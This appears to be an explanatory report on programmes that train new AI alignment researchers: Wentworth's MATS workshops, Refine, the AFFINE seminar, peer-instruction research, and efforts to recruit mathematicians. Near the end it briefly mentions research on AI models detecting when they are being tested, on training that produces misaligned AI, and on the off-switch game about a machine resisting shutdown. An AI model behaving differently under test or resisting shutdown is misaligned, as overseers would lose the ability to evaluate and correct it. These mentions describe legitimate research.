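In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth argued that vague arguments are easy to make. He sees the central work of most projects, and most of their value and difficulty, as finding precise versions of the concepts that make those arguments hold.

The workshop used the idea of a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, from an essay by the researcher Andrew Critch that participants read beforehand. It had five steps:

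1. Groups of two or three spend about ten minutes writing a mathematical definition. It should be precise, assume as little as possible and serve the purposes for which people want the concept.
2. The groups compare their definitions for about five minutes.
3. Everyone takes one group's definition and either makes it more precise or finds mistakes in it.
4. They define any other concept on which it depends. In this workshop that was power, or control.
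5. They apply the definition to a real problem and ask what would go wrong if somebody relied on it heavily. The problem here was "boxed" AI, meaning an AI that acts on the world only through certain channels and does not look for others.

Suppose a group divides the world into an inside, an outside and a boundary, and proposes that something is a boundary if, once you know its present state, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. Human skin fails this test because people remember things that leave no trace on their skin. Someone who read this morning that the trains are on strike still remembers it tonight, so knowing about the strike helps you predict what is in their head. The group can fix the definition by using the boundary's whole history, including the light that reached the reader's eyes in the morning.

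A workshop two days later added two checks. The first was to state what kind of object the definition takes as input and what kind it returns as output. The second was to ask what could change without affecting whether the definition applies. This second check exposes a weakness in the repaired version, since a rock sealed in a box could satisfy it as well as a person does. The definition may correctly describe a barrier to information, but it describes nothing specific to agents.

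Subramani called the exercise very useful and fun, and was surprised that interesting ideas came so easily. None of the participants thought they had found the right definition, which gave them plenty to discuss in the last step.

A reader of *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* objected that some concepts have no single right definition, and that a researcher can become so attached to a neat definition that they overlook what it leaves out. Wentworth replied that if no right definition exists, the concept itself was usually confused. Even if he is correct, a beginner cannot easily tell a confused concept from a sound one that nobody has yet defined well.

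### The conjecture workshop

In the last workshop of theory week, participants had to state a conjecture in everyday concepts, translate it into mathematics and try to prove it. Subramani found the idea exciting but could not quickly think of a suitable conjecture, and worked on a statement that did not really make sense.

Many other participants got stuck at the same point. They turned an intuitive concept into a precise one and stopped there, so they had no claim to prove. Replying to Subramani, Wentworth said this was the one workshop in which he had made a real mistake. He had not stressed enough that a conjecture usually needs two sets of properties, one assumed and the other derived from the first.

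The boundary example shows what was missing. The group could start from these assumptions:

- At the beginning, the inside and outside are independent once you know the state of the boundary.
- The inside then changes only in response to itself, the boundary and its own chance events, and the same holds for the outside.
- Each part of the boundary responds to only one of the two sides, apart from the boundary itself and its own chance events.

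The conjecture is that the inside and outside remain independent given the boundary's full history. In symbols, P(I and O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B), where I, O and B are the histories of the inside, outside and boundary. The probability of all three histories together is the product of the probabilities of the starting state and of every later change. Each factor involves the inside or the outside but never both, so the product splits into one part for each, and the equation follows.

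The group can then test whether every assumption is necessary. Suppose the boundary has a door that opens when somebody on either side pushes it, which breaks the third assumption. If you see the door open and learn that nobody outside pushed it, you can infer that somebody inside did. The outside carries information about the inside even when you know everything the boundary did, so the conjecture is false without that assumption. Participants who stopped at a definition missed this kind of discovery.

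Wentworth had run the workshop before with participants who were selected differently and needed different help. Another organiser could now easily add his correction to the instructions, but it took an experienced person to see why the group was stuck.

### Exercises that were too hard

Experiment week also went badly for some participants. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, then had to analyse how its error would change if they altered its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One way is to compute the Hessian, a table of the error's second derivatives with a row and a column for each weight. Its eigenvectors are directions of change in the weights, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the error curves in those directions. A network with 40,000 weights has a Hessian with 1.6 billion entries, so a beginner also has to find a way to avoid computing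 every entry.

Subramani and some others did not get far, and they had the same trouble two days later when they were supposed to interpret the results. Wentworth later recommended his recorded lectures on applied linear algebra for this material. He made them too late for this cohort, but the participants' confusions influenced what he covered.

In another exercise, participants had to imagine a computer that finishes any program almost instantly, and write a program for it that would, for example, find the goals implied by a description of a bacterium. The aim was to discover which obstacles remain when computing power is not a constraint. Subramani could not think how to begin, and so never reached those obstacles.

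Wentworth agreed that many of the exercises needed more time. He also warned that people cannot predict from the descriptions which ones will help them, and so need to try them all. If he is right, a programme that wants to shorten its course cannot easily decide which exercises to cut.

### The cost in mentor hours

Twenty-four workshops of one to two hours take 24 to 48 hours of the mentor's time for the whole group, and probably nearer 24, since most lasted about an hour. Meeting one fellow for the usual 2 hours a week over ten weeks takes 20 hours. The course therefore takes less of the mentor's time than individual meetings once the group has two or three members.

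Wentworth had about a dozen people in the previous summer's group. If the winter group was the same size, the workshops took him 2 to 4 hours per person, compared with 240 hours in total for individual meetings. MATS had 58 fellows and 17 mentors that winter, or 3.4 fellows per mentor. The ratio rose slightly to 4.0 the following summer, interrupting its long fall.

These figures leave out preparation, which could easily double the time required the first time somebody teaches the course. One workshop, in which participants presented their plans and Wentworth commented, also takes longer as the group grows. At ten minutes each, a dozen people would fill the two hours. Subramani thought most of this session's value came from Wentworth's interesting incidental remarks, and that reading a lot of Wentworth's posts would provide the same benefit.

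The course came before the research phase and did not replace it. For fellows who already have a mentor, the 24 to 48 hours are extra time, which the mentor recovers only if the fellows later need less help. The time saving is clearer for applicants whom a programme would otherwise turn away, since they could do most of the exercises with each other without taking anyone else's time.

### The five-year and three-year estimates

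In September 2022, before the course that Subramani attended, Wentworth estimated that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work. He guessed that about 75 per cent of those who come from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help with alignment. His own first idea, in about 2016, was another common one, in which an AI learns what people want by cooperating with them. By then he had spent about five years on related problems, which he thought had shortened his path by three or four years.

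Wentworth believed that newcomers progress much faster when they actively look for holes in their own plans. He estimated that the summer programme had saved its median participant about three years, because participants' project ideas seemed about as good as those of a typical person three years further on. According to MATS, the programme ran for 13 weeks, five online and eight in person, so a gain of three years would be about twelve times the normal speed.

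Both estimates are personal impressions. Wentworth said the first rested on very limited data and called the second "very tentative and subjective". He had no comparison group, so he could not know how much the same people would have improved in three months of reading and arguing on their own. MATS had also selected them, and people who get into a competitive programme may learn faster than the typical newcomer.

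Wentworth's way of judging progress could also have inflated the estimate. The summer group had spent two days learning to predict his objections and a third day learning to predict Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Their later ideas would have seemed more mature to Wentworth even if they had only learned what he dislikes. He suggested using how often people change projects as a rough measure of progress, and most of the group had changed projects several times. But people may change projects either because they understand the problem better or because an admired mentor looked unimpressed.

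Thomas Larsen, a participant in the summer group, estimated that MATS had helped him learn alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. MATS quotes this estimate in a promotional profile, *Thomas Larsen*, and he had by then attended a second cohort under Nate Soares. Rocket and colleagues found that fellows in a later, mostly experimental cohort reported more modest gains, rating the improvement in their research taste at 1.35 points out of 10 on average, less than the 1.93 they gave for breadth of knowledge. These are self-ratings, and nobody can convert the points into years.

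A fair test would take few resources. A programme could collect project ideas before and after the course from participants and applicants who narrowly missed a place, then ask several theorists, not just Wentworth, to rate them without knowing who wrote what.

One reader asked Wentworth whether he should put training ahead of his own research if the three-year figure was right. He replied that he still expected more from research, because the field needs a paradigm before it can absorb many people, and finding one is a technical problem. But he planned to expand the training for the next round and pass most of the work to others.

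### What participants did afterwards

Larsen continued his MATS research at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Subramani finished the workshops preferring theory and writing to experiments, but later founded Aether, a laboratory that studies the safety of agents built on language models, and began a PhD in Toronto, according to the forum profile RohanS. Coefficient Giving's *Rohan Subramani* lists a grantmaking job that began in May 2026.

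Both have had successful careers in AI safety, but neither has become a mentor in agent foundations. Two people from two groups are too few to show what usually happens, especially since people with public profiles tend to be the successful ones. Still, their paths resemble those of MIRI's younger researchers, most of whom also left theory within a few years.

The exercises changed between the two rounds. Wentworth had called the days spent predicting his and Yudkowsky's objections relatively costly and advised most groups not to copy them, and they do not appear in Subramani's schedule. At least one person still tried the idea without Wentworth. Nicholas Kross, a commenter on Wentworth's post, described meeting somebody at a conference who played the part of Wentworth. That conversation and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky persuaded Kross to drop some weak ideas and study the main problems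 in more depth.

### Refine and its generalist mentor

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that newcomers who learn from a specialist also adopt that specialist's view of the problem, and then find it hard to explore a very different approach. He described MATS as an "accelerated PhD" for established research agendas, whereas Refine was meant to produce people with radically different agendas of their own. Relying on a generalist would also save specialists' time, which he considered scarce.

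The Long-Term Future Fund paid for a programme with five participants, which ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. The participants spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how one can know anything about alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant repeatedly developed an idea and discussed its assumptions, interesting parts and limits with Shimi. If they saw a clear way to improve the idea, the participant worked on the questions the discussion had raised, and otherwise wrote the idea up and began another.

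Shimi's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants met the target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, the fourth had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before doing alignment research.

Refine still had benefits. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had helped them more than what they would otherwise have done. Several established researchers thought the participants understood alignment deeply by the end, but others were critical, and some of the five had worked in the field before. One participant, Linda Linsefors, was a mentor at AFFINE's 2026 seminar.

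The target was also extremely demanding. Agent foundations has perhaps 5 to 15 senior theorists after more than a decade, so one would expect a result of zero out of five even from a good programme that had only three months to turn people into authors of new agendas.

Shimi blamed his own choices more than the idea of a generalist mentor. He had advertised mainly among people already close to AI safety, so people such as linguists or sociologists were unlikely to apply. Most participants did well on the traits he now considered essential, such as tolerance for the strains of independent research and the ability to admit mistakes and change course, but each needed to improve in at least one. He had also moved too quickly to giving feedback on individual ideas. He concluded that the programme should have begun with explicit exercises, attempts to find flaws in views of alignment, and a broad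 overview of existing research.

He also expected this order to make better use of the mentor's time. In the actual programme, he had to work out how each half-formed idea related to alignment before he could comment on it. Participants who already understood the problem could have done much of that work themselves.

Shimi and Wentworth both came to favour having newcomers criticise plans at an early stage. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently, because Refine's reading list included an essay by Wentworth, who had also agreed to evaluate some of the programme's results. Shimi did not test his conclusion. He ended Refine after one cohort, partly because MATS was expanding and he thought his own research at Conjecture was more neglected.

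### Whether close mentoring passes on the mentor's errors

Shimi's worry about specialists came up again in the discussion of Wentworth's post. Radford Neal pictured a newcomer who suggests one idea after another while a mentor explains why each will fail. If one explanation is wrong, a newcomer used to accepting them is unlikely to notice. Neal thought a dismissal was easier to question in a paper than in conversation with a mentor. GeneSmith added that a faster route into the field could make this worse, because the most talented people would compete to take it and all hear the same plausible mistake.

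Wentworth replied that he does not teach this way. He gives fellows little direct feedback on their ideas, mainly because he does not want them to get used to deferring to his judgement. He prefers that they do the exercises with peers they feel free to contradict, and he wants them to look for flaws in their own plans. GeneSmith accepted this answer.

The exception was the few days that the summer group spent learning to predict Wentworth's objections. He asked them to build a separate "John model", a mental imitation of him that they could consult without adopting its opinions. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought that keeping this separation might be the most important part of the exercise. He had the impression that too many people had trained an inner Yudkowsky and ended up thinking in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth believed his group had avoided this.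 Several times when he disagreed with one participant, the participant replied that the John model had predicted the objection, which implied that the participant had considered his view and rejected it. Wentworth admitted that this was only indirect evidence, since a person can reject a mentor's conclusions and still think in the mentor's concepts.

A mentor who says little can also influence people by choosing their exercises and reading. The second game tree drew on criticisms by Wentworth and Yudkowsky, and the failures that came up most often would partly have reflected that selection. Wentworth also counted using AI to help with alignment among the bad ideas newcomers should outgrow. Evan Hubinger, an established alignment researcher, disagreed in the same discussion and called such suggestions reasonable, although he considered them whole research topics rather than solutions. A participant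 who took only Wentworth's course might have learned to drop these ideas without hearing the case for them.

Too little deference is also a problem. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, treats the spread of naive views and the spread of overly deferential ones as equally real dangers of rapid growth. tsvibt complains that researchers rarely build on what others have learned, and advises newcomers to study earlier conclusions closely while still doubting the assumptions behind them. This is harder than accepting or ignoring a mentor's views, and a beginner may need help to do it.

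It is sensible to ask peers for help finding plain errors, since a second person can often see a gap the first missed. Peers are less reliable when everyone in the group has read the same few authors. Refine's selection had this weakness even though the programme looked for unusual people. A programme that relies on peers as critics would benefit from admitting some people who learned to think about agents from other sources.

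## A case report on fellows teaching each other

AFFINE's seminar near Prague relied on peers more than Wentworth's course or Refine did. Thirty participants lived in a chateau at Hostačov from 28 April to 28 May 2026 and learned mostly from one another. *AFFINE a retrospective*, which the organisers published about a month later, gives two reasons for this design. There are too few good mentors to expand the usual arrangement, in which one mentor teaches a few newcomers. The organisers also doubted that this arrangement encourages independence, so they might have relied on peers even if mentors had been plentiful.

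The subject was the alignment of superintelligent AI, which is broader than agent foundations but includes much of it. Mateusz Bagiński, who led the research side, had been a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, with tsvibt as his mentor. Participants needed no prior knowledge of AI safety. Most had a background in science, engineering or mathematics, and some wanted to go into governance or public communication rather than research.

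### How the teaching worked

The organisers listed topics they thought likely to matter. A participant picked one, read about it, discussed it with others and then taught it to someone. An app held the reading material and let participants mark which topics they were willing to explain. Suppose someone wanted to understand quantilizers, which are AI systems that choose at random among the best few per cent of possible actions instead of always taking the best. They could look up who had offered to explain the topic and arrange a session for the next day. The organisers thought the explainer would benefit too, because preparing to teach an idea makes people reorganise what they know about it.

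AFFINE explained in a later request for funding that each week had four days of planned talks and workshops and two days of "unconference", in which participants proposed and led the sessions. Abram Demski spoke by video link about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody optimises for it. Participants could also meet one to one with mentors, some of whom stayed for the month while others visited. Much of the remaining time went on arguments at whiteboards, which the organisers came to regard as the most valuable part of the seminar.

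AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) describes a more rigid original plan, in which participants would mix during the first week and then settle into fixed groups of three to five. Linda Linsefors, who has run AI Safety Camp, commented that fixed groups would be a mistake. One of the organisers, plex, also preferred flexible groups, because each change of partner gives people someone new to tutor.

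Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research, had a more basic objection. Mayer found that newcomers avoid the hard problems by retreating into reading or linear algebra, where the next step is clear. Mayer thought a month of learning topics could make this worse, and saw no sign that the organisers knew which research skills they wanted to teach. Bagiński replied that people first need to know which lines of thought fail and why, and that those who did well could learn the research skills over the following eleven months. His answer depended on a year-long fellowship that AFFINE had not started by mid-2026.

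### When participants chased visible results

AFFINE had told applicants that it did not expect new research within the month, but many participants tried to produce something to show. About halfway through, the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, because participants were putting far too much effort into visible output and too little into understanding the problem. One participant was very impressed, and had never heard of another event's organisers doing this.

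The organisers concluded that it does not help to tell people that nobody will judge them on output. People still assume they are being judged on something and try to guess what. The organisers reported that they solved this by stating the aim outright, which was to work on ambitious theory, with no experiments and nothing on which anyone could make much headway in a month. They believed that participants thought more freely as a result but admitted that they could not measure this. Their main evidence was how often participants filled and refilled the whiteboards, which people can do without understanding anything better.

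Before the seminar, tsvibt had warned of this problem in a comment on AFFINE's plan, posted under the name Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, that asking participants to present what they had learned could create a pressure to publish like the one in universities. The comment suggested giving full credit for a talk about a basic question that the speaker had thought about for a long time without any result, as long as the speaker explained why the obvious answers were unsatisfying. AFFINE also intended to offer about ten participants a funded year and to choose them partly for how well they helped others, so anyone who wanted a place had a reason to be seen teaching.

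### What the ratings measure

A month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, according to *AFFINE a retrospective*. They rated its effect on their view of the alignment problem at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8 and its effect on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in contact with 7.3 people from the seminar and felt able to ask more than ten for a small favour, such as comments on a draft. The organisers did not say how many people answered, and warned readers against taking the numbers seriously.

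The number of contacts is the most useful of these figures, because it counts something that participants did. Seven contacts is about a quarter of the 29 other participants, though some of the contacts may have been mentors or staff. Theorists are scattered and often work alone, so a newcomer who leaves with seven people to consult can get help that a textbook could not provide. But one month is a short time, and many such contacts presumably fade.

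The 8.6 means participants felt their view of the problem had changed a great deal. It does not show that the new view was more accurate, since someone the group had persuaded of a mistaken theory could sincerely answer 10. People also tend to give high ratings to a free month in the countryside with interesting company. All five of Refine's participants said they would highly recommend that programme, but none met its target.

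A blind comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would suit both Wentworth's course and AFFINE. AFFINE had enough applicants to open an online version, so many probably came close to getting in. A year after the seminar, the fellows and these applicants could look for the flaws in an unfamiliar definition of an agent. Drawing lots among borderline applicants would be better, because the two groups would then differ only by chance. But with thirty people in each group, the test would be likely to detect a difference only if it were about 0.7 standard deviations or more. That would be a very large effect for one month, so AFFINE would need to combine the results of several seminars.

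### How much mentoring the seminar still used

AFFINE thanked 19 mentors for a seminar of 30, or one for every 1.6 participants. Dovetail, which does not claim to need fewer mentors, planned for two or three fellows per mentor. But most of AFFINE's mentors contributed only a talk or a few conversations, so hours are a better measure of mentoring than the number of mentors.

AFFINE had announced two full-time mentors on site. If each worked eight hours on all 23 weekdays, they supplied 368 hours, or about 12 per participant. That is nearly 3 hours a week each, close to the mean that MATS fellows reported in winter 2023–24. The estimate is rough because it includes working hours the two did not spend with participants and leaves out the other 17 mentors. Still, peer teaching probably did not reduce total mentoring by much.

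The seminar did save the most senior people's time. Demski, one of the 5 to 15 senior theorists in agent foundations, could reach all thirty participants with one remote talk. The full-time mentors were not from that small group of theorists.

Participants taught each other most of the background material and could check each other's reasoning at the whiteboard. The seminar did not test whether they could help each other choose research problems, because nobody had to carry out a project. After a month of living together, participants presumably had a good idea of who thought clearly, but a funder who knows none of them has little reason to trust their recommendations, so a newcomer would still need a reference from a mentor. The organisers also seem to have found that participants needed more personal guidance, since they want to give each one a named mentor at future seminars.

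### Peer teaching in university courses

The evidence on peer teaching in universities is much stronger. Lecturers have long used peer instruction, in which students answer a question alone, discuss it with a partner and then answer it again. *Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts* (Versteeg, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2018) compared this method with solitary reflection among 317 first-year medical students in Leiden. The students answered multiple-choice questions on two concepts, the resistance and the compliance (stretchiness) of organs such as blood vessels. Students in some seminar groups then discussed one of the concepts with a randomly chosen partner, while those in the other groups silently explained their answers to themselves.

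The average score, out of 2 points, rose by 0.27 after discussion (from 0.77 to 1.04) and by 0.16 after silent reflection (from 0.70 to 0.86). The difference between the gains was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small. After accounting for students' earlier answers, the choice of method explained about 1.2 per cent of the remaining variation in final scores. When students had to apply the concepts in a setting that the course had not covered, the two groups scored about the same, 0.80 after discussion and 0.82 after reflection. This result matters most for research, because researchers constantly have to use ideas in new settings.

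Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, followed 208 students in six of their own psychology classes. The share of correct answers rose from 65 to 72 per cent after students discussed the question with a partner, an effect of 0.37 standard deviations. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time. In Leiden, silent reflection alone produced more than half as much improvement as discussion did.

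Partners did more than defer to whoever seemed surer. Tullis and Goldstone calculated that 69 per cent of the final answers would have been correct if every pair had adopted the more confident student's answer, and 80 per cent if every pair had recognised the right answer whenever one of them had it. Discussion therefore achieved a little under half of the improvement possible from sharing what the two students already knew.

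These results probably apply fairly well to much of what AFFINE's participants taught each other. Goodhart's law and quantilizers are existing ideas with published explanations, so a participant who doubts a peer's explanation can check it. But both studies used multiple-choice questions, where the right answer was already known and listed among the options. In open research, nobody knows whether the group is considering the right answer, or whether the question makes sense.

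### Errors that a whole group shares

Peer instruction works mainly because one partner already has the right answer. In Leiden, Versteeg and colleagues found that 63 per cent of students with a wrong answer corrected it after talking to a partner who had the right one. Only 19 per cent did so if their partner was also wrong, slightly fewer than the 22 per cent who corrected their answer after silent reflection. When both partners began with the same wrong answer, both were still wrong after the discussion in 74 per cent of cases.

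Agreement also makes people more confident. Tullis and Goldstone report that partners who agreed at the start changed their answers less than 3 per cent of the time. Their confidence rose by about one point on a ten-point scale even when they were wrong, and by only a third of a point more when they were right.

In a course, the teacher deals with this problem. Tullis and Goldstone gave their students the right answer after every discussion. *Ten quick tips for creating an effective lesson* advises that if the whole class has chosen the same wrong answer, teachers should skip the discussion and address the misconception themselves. *Using Peer Discussion Facilitated by Clicker Questions in an Informal Education Setting*, a study of lessons for farmers, cites research on undergraduates that found discussion works especially well when the instructor explains the answer afterwards.

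AFFINE's mentors could do the same for established material if they heard the mistake, but they might not, because participants arranged sessions among themselves and each decided what they were fit to explain. These judgements are useful but unreliable. Tullis and Goldstone's figures imply that when a student gave one right answer and one wrong one, and was surer of one than the other, the surer answer was right about 70 per cent of the time. Mistakes can also build up when pupils become teachers. If each explanation had a 90 per cent chance of passing on an idea intact, the idea would still be intact after three explanations only 73 per cent of the time.

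As a precaution, a mentor could listen to each participant's explanation of a topic before the app offers it to others. At twenty minutes a topic and three topics for each of the thirty participants, this would take 30 hours. It would use the mentor's time efficiently, since correcting one participant also protects everyone that person later teaches.

No such check exists for open questions, and the mentors may share the group's mistake. As with Wentworth's exercises, the best protection is to include people who disagree. Tullis and Goldstone noticed that students tended to sit next to others who gave the same answers, and suggested pairing students at random to produce more disagreement. Richard Ngo raised a similar concern about AFFINE's admissions. AFFINE wanted "decent team players" who would care about saving the world, and Ngo thought these criteria could exclude some of the most interesting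 candidates and attract people with a narrow range of motives. In reply, plex said the aim was only to keep out people who were recklessly disruptive or closed to other views, and that disagreeable people who cared about the truth were welcome.

The organisers invited some of their critics. Ngo, Linsefors and Mayer had reservations about the plan and later served as mentors. But nearly everyone who came assumed that superintelligent AI is a grave danger and that most current safety research avoids the central problem, so the group was poorly placed to notice if either assumption was wrong.

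### Costs, the online version and plans for a second seminar

AFFINE budgeted $179,520 for the seminar, which a private funder covered in February 2026. For thirty participants, that is about $6,000 each, a seventh of the $40,800 that MATS needs for an additional fellow. This is partly because a MATS fellowship is longer, at ten weeks, but AFFINE cost only a third as much even per week. The seminar was free and included food and accommodation, but AFFINE had no money for stipends unless it could raise more, so only people who could go a month without pay could attend.

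The year-long fellowship would have cost far more. AFFINE asked for up to $1.6 million for the seminar and fellowship together, which works out at about $144,000 for each of ten fellows over the additional eleven months. It also proposed a minimal version, costing $240,000 in total, that would have supported perhaps three to seven people on very small stipends. The organisers guessed that the seminar alone would deliver 44 per cent of the full plan's value and the minimal version 70 per cent, though plex later thought these figures too optimistic for a tight budget. tsvibt urged donors to fund at least the minimal version, because learning to approach the alignment problem probably takes several years and much of what people gain in a month could be wasted without further support.

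On 15 April, two weeks before the start, Bagiński and Roberts opened the seminar to remote participants because so many people had applied. According to *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, remote participants could watch the main talks live or recorded, join Saturday discussions, and talk to mentors and on-site participants in a shared chat. The organisers expected most of them to spend 5 to 10 hours a week on it. The online version had no mentored projects, and the organisers did not stream group workshops. A recorded talk can reach any number of people without extra work from the speaker, but remote participants missed most of the whiteboard conversations that the organisers valued most. The retrospective gives no results for remote participants.

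The organisers want to run the seminar again, with a clearer statement of its purpose, a curriculum that begins with the hard problems, and practice at Builder/Breaker, a game tsvibt recommends in which players propose plans and attack them. They also intend to keep some places for people in governance, who reported that the seminar had helped them more than events designed for their own field. In its mid-2026 funding request, AFFINE gave January as the date of the second seminar and said the PIBBSS organisers were interested in working with them. AFFINE also planned to study Wentworth's MATS programme and MIRI's old workshops. The grant would pay three people the minimum wage for two months while they prepared and looked for money for the event. By early December, AFFINE's account on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, showed that it had received $10,000 for this preparation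 in about July and withdrawn it about a month later.

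## Recruiting help from mathematics, computer science and AI systems

AFFINE tried to manage with few senior theorists, while other programmes have looked for people who are already senior in a related field. Mathematics and computer science departments employ many professors who have supervised doctoral students for decades. Teaching some of them the alignment problem might take months, whereas a fellow needs many years to become a senior theorist.

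Such a professor can already teach probability or logic, check a proof, notice when a student is stuck, and write a reference that other academics trust. The professor would still have to learn which questions matter for alignment and how to tell when a formal definition misses the intended idea. A senior theorist who guides two fellows for ten weeks, at the usual 2 hours a week each, spends 40 hours on them. If the same 40 hours of conversation could prepare one professor, that professor might supervise several doctoral students over the following years. The estimate of 40 hours to prepare a professor is a guess, but the professor could do most of the necessary reading alone.

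Finding interested mathematicians seems fairly easy. Many want to contribute, according to *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's description of a six-week programme in late 2025. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommended lasting partnerships on AI safety and other subjects, with trainees at the centre. The recommendation doesn't commit anyone to supervising, so programmes that have recruited outsiders are better evidence.

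### What the recruiting programmes have produced

PIBBSS, the fellowship that PrincInt now runs, has published the most complete results. Its first round, in 2022, paired 20 fellows from fields such as philosophy, physics, neuroscience and evolutionary biology with 14 alignment mentors. The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk and then twelve weeks on a project. PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of them made interesting progress and that the round led to 3 to 5 long-term collaborations.

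Ten of the PIBBSS mentors answered a survey. Six thought the fellowship was a better use of their time than the alternative, and two thought it was equally good. Most MATS mentors, by contrast, expected to do less of their own research if they took on an extra fellow. The PIBBSS mentors may have been happier because their fellows knew things they did not, and several said a fellow's perspective had helped their own thinking.

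The programme still used a lot of mentoring, with only 1.4 fellows per mentor, and fellows with little research experience had a harder time. Outsiders therefore take up mentors' time at first and relieve the shortage only if they later guide others. At least one PIBBSS fellow has done so. Mateusz Bagiński was a fellow in 2024 and an AFFINE mentor two years later.

The Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, offers much longer training. It advertised two-year postdoctoral positions jointly with PrincInt, at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, with guidance from both mathematicians and AI safety researchers. Kasra Rafi, who co-founded the institute's centre for AI, hoped to train young researchers "genuinely bilingual in math and AI", according to *Introducing the Fields Centre for Mathematical AI*. Postdocs already have a doctorate, so some could be ready to supervise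 after two years. But applications closed in January 2026, so nobody can complete the two years before 2028. The advertised topics, which include tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples (data attribution), also concern neural networks rather than agents, so any mentors the scheme produces will probably work on interpretability.

Iliad recruits at several levels. Levine lists its month-long Intensive, a full-time theory course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. In early 2026, PIBBSS and Iliad ran a six-week residency for people who had a doctorate or were well on the way to one. It paid $6,000 to $15,000. Residents were to write a research proposal, and Iliad would help them seek funding for another 6 to 24 months, in some cases to start a research group. Because a new group needs a leader, the residency was one of the few programmes that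 aimed to turn outsiders directly into potential mentors. Iliad has not published how many groups started. Its conferences introduce mathematicians to the field and to each other, but do not match them with students to supervise.

By far the largest attempt is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set up in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, advertised AISI's alignment conference to users of the proof checker Lean in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025). He said a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory and other areas of theory to work on safety, including people new to the subject.

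UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60 with a total of £27 million. The average grant, about £450,000, would pay for more than eleven additional MATS fellows. AISI's staff helped the shortlisted applicants explain how their research would improve alignment. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grantees can also discuss ideas with an alignment researcher throughout their projects. If each of the 60 projects used an hour of the researchers' time every fortnight, AISI would need to supply 30 hours a week, less than one full-time job.

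Some of the money pays for juniors working under experienced academics. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen received a grant for three principal investigators that supports five full-time researchers for two years to study whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them. McAleese counted only 8 FTEs in all of agent foundations, so this one grant in another part of alignment supports more than half as many. This is good evidence that established academics can take on newcomers quickly once they have money.

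Little of that capacity helps agent foundations. The closest project may be Ben Van Roy's at Stanford. According to Stanford's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned AI. Much of the rest of the portfolio is less related to agent foundations. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of training more predictable. The Alignment Project has brought existing supervisors into alignment, but it has not yet shown that they can guide a fellow on a question such as embedded agency.

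Universities have also begun to train people without a special programme. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, has an alignment group at the University of Texas at Austin. Doctoral students in such a group can learn from an experienced adviser for years, but it is too early to know whether they will become mentors. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, teaches a graduate course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*. A course can teach background to a whole class at once, but its students still need research supervisors.

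The most direct test of the proposal will begin in January 2027. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, is scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. Thirty is at least twice the number of senior theorists in agent foundations. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes a plan to teach them the existing theory quickly through seminars, guest lectures and working groups. The main measure of success will be how many of them are supervising a student on alignment two years later.

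### Whether outsiders choose questions that suit their own field

Specialists who move into a new subject tend to look for problems they can solve with familiar tools. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who urges colleagues to work on AI safety but thinks they cope with heavy subjects by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles".

The programmes' problem lists give some support to this worry. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a prominent place to debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other so that a weaker judge can decide who is right. AISI wants to know when such methods reward good behaviour, when they provably cannot work, and how large the judge's errors could be. Complexity theorists have long studied how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover, so they can start almost at once. Much of Roth's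 course likewise applies existing results on voting, prediction and economic incentives to AI. But it also includes the off-switch game, in which a machine must decide whether to let a person turn it off, a problem close to the study of corrigibility.

PIBBSS suspected that academic career pressures led its first fellows to aim for something like a journal paper instead of a quick forum post, and sometimes influenced their choice of topic. As a result, other researchers had less to criticise during the fellowship.

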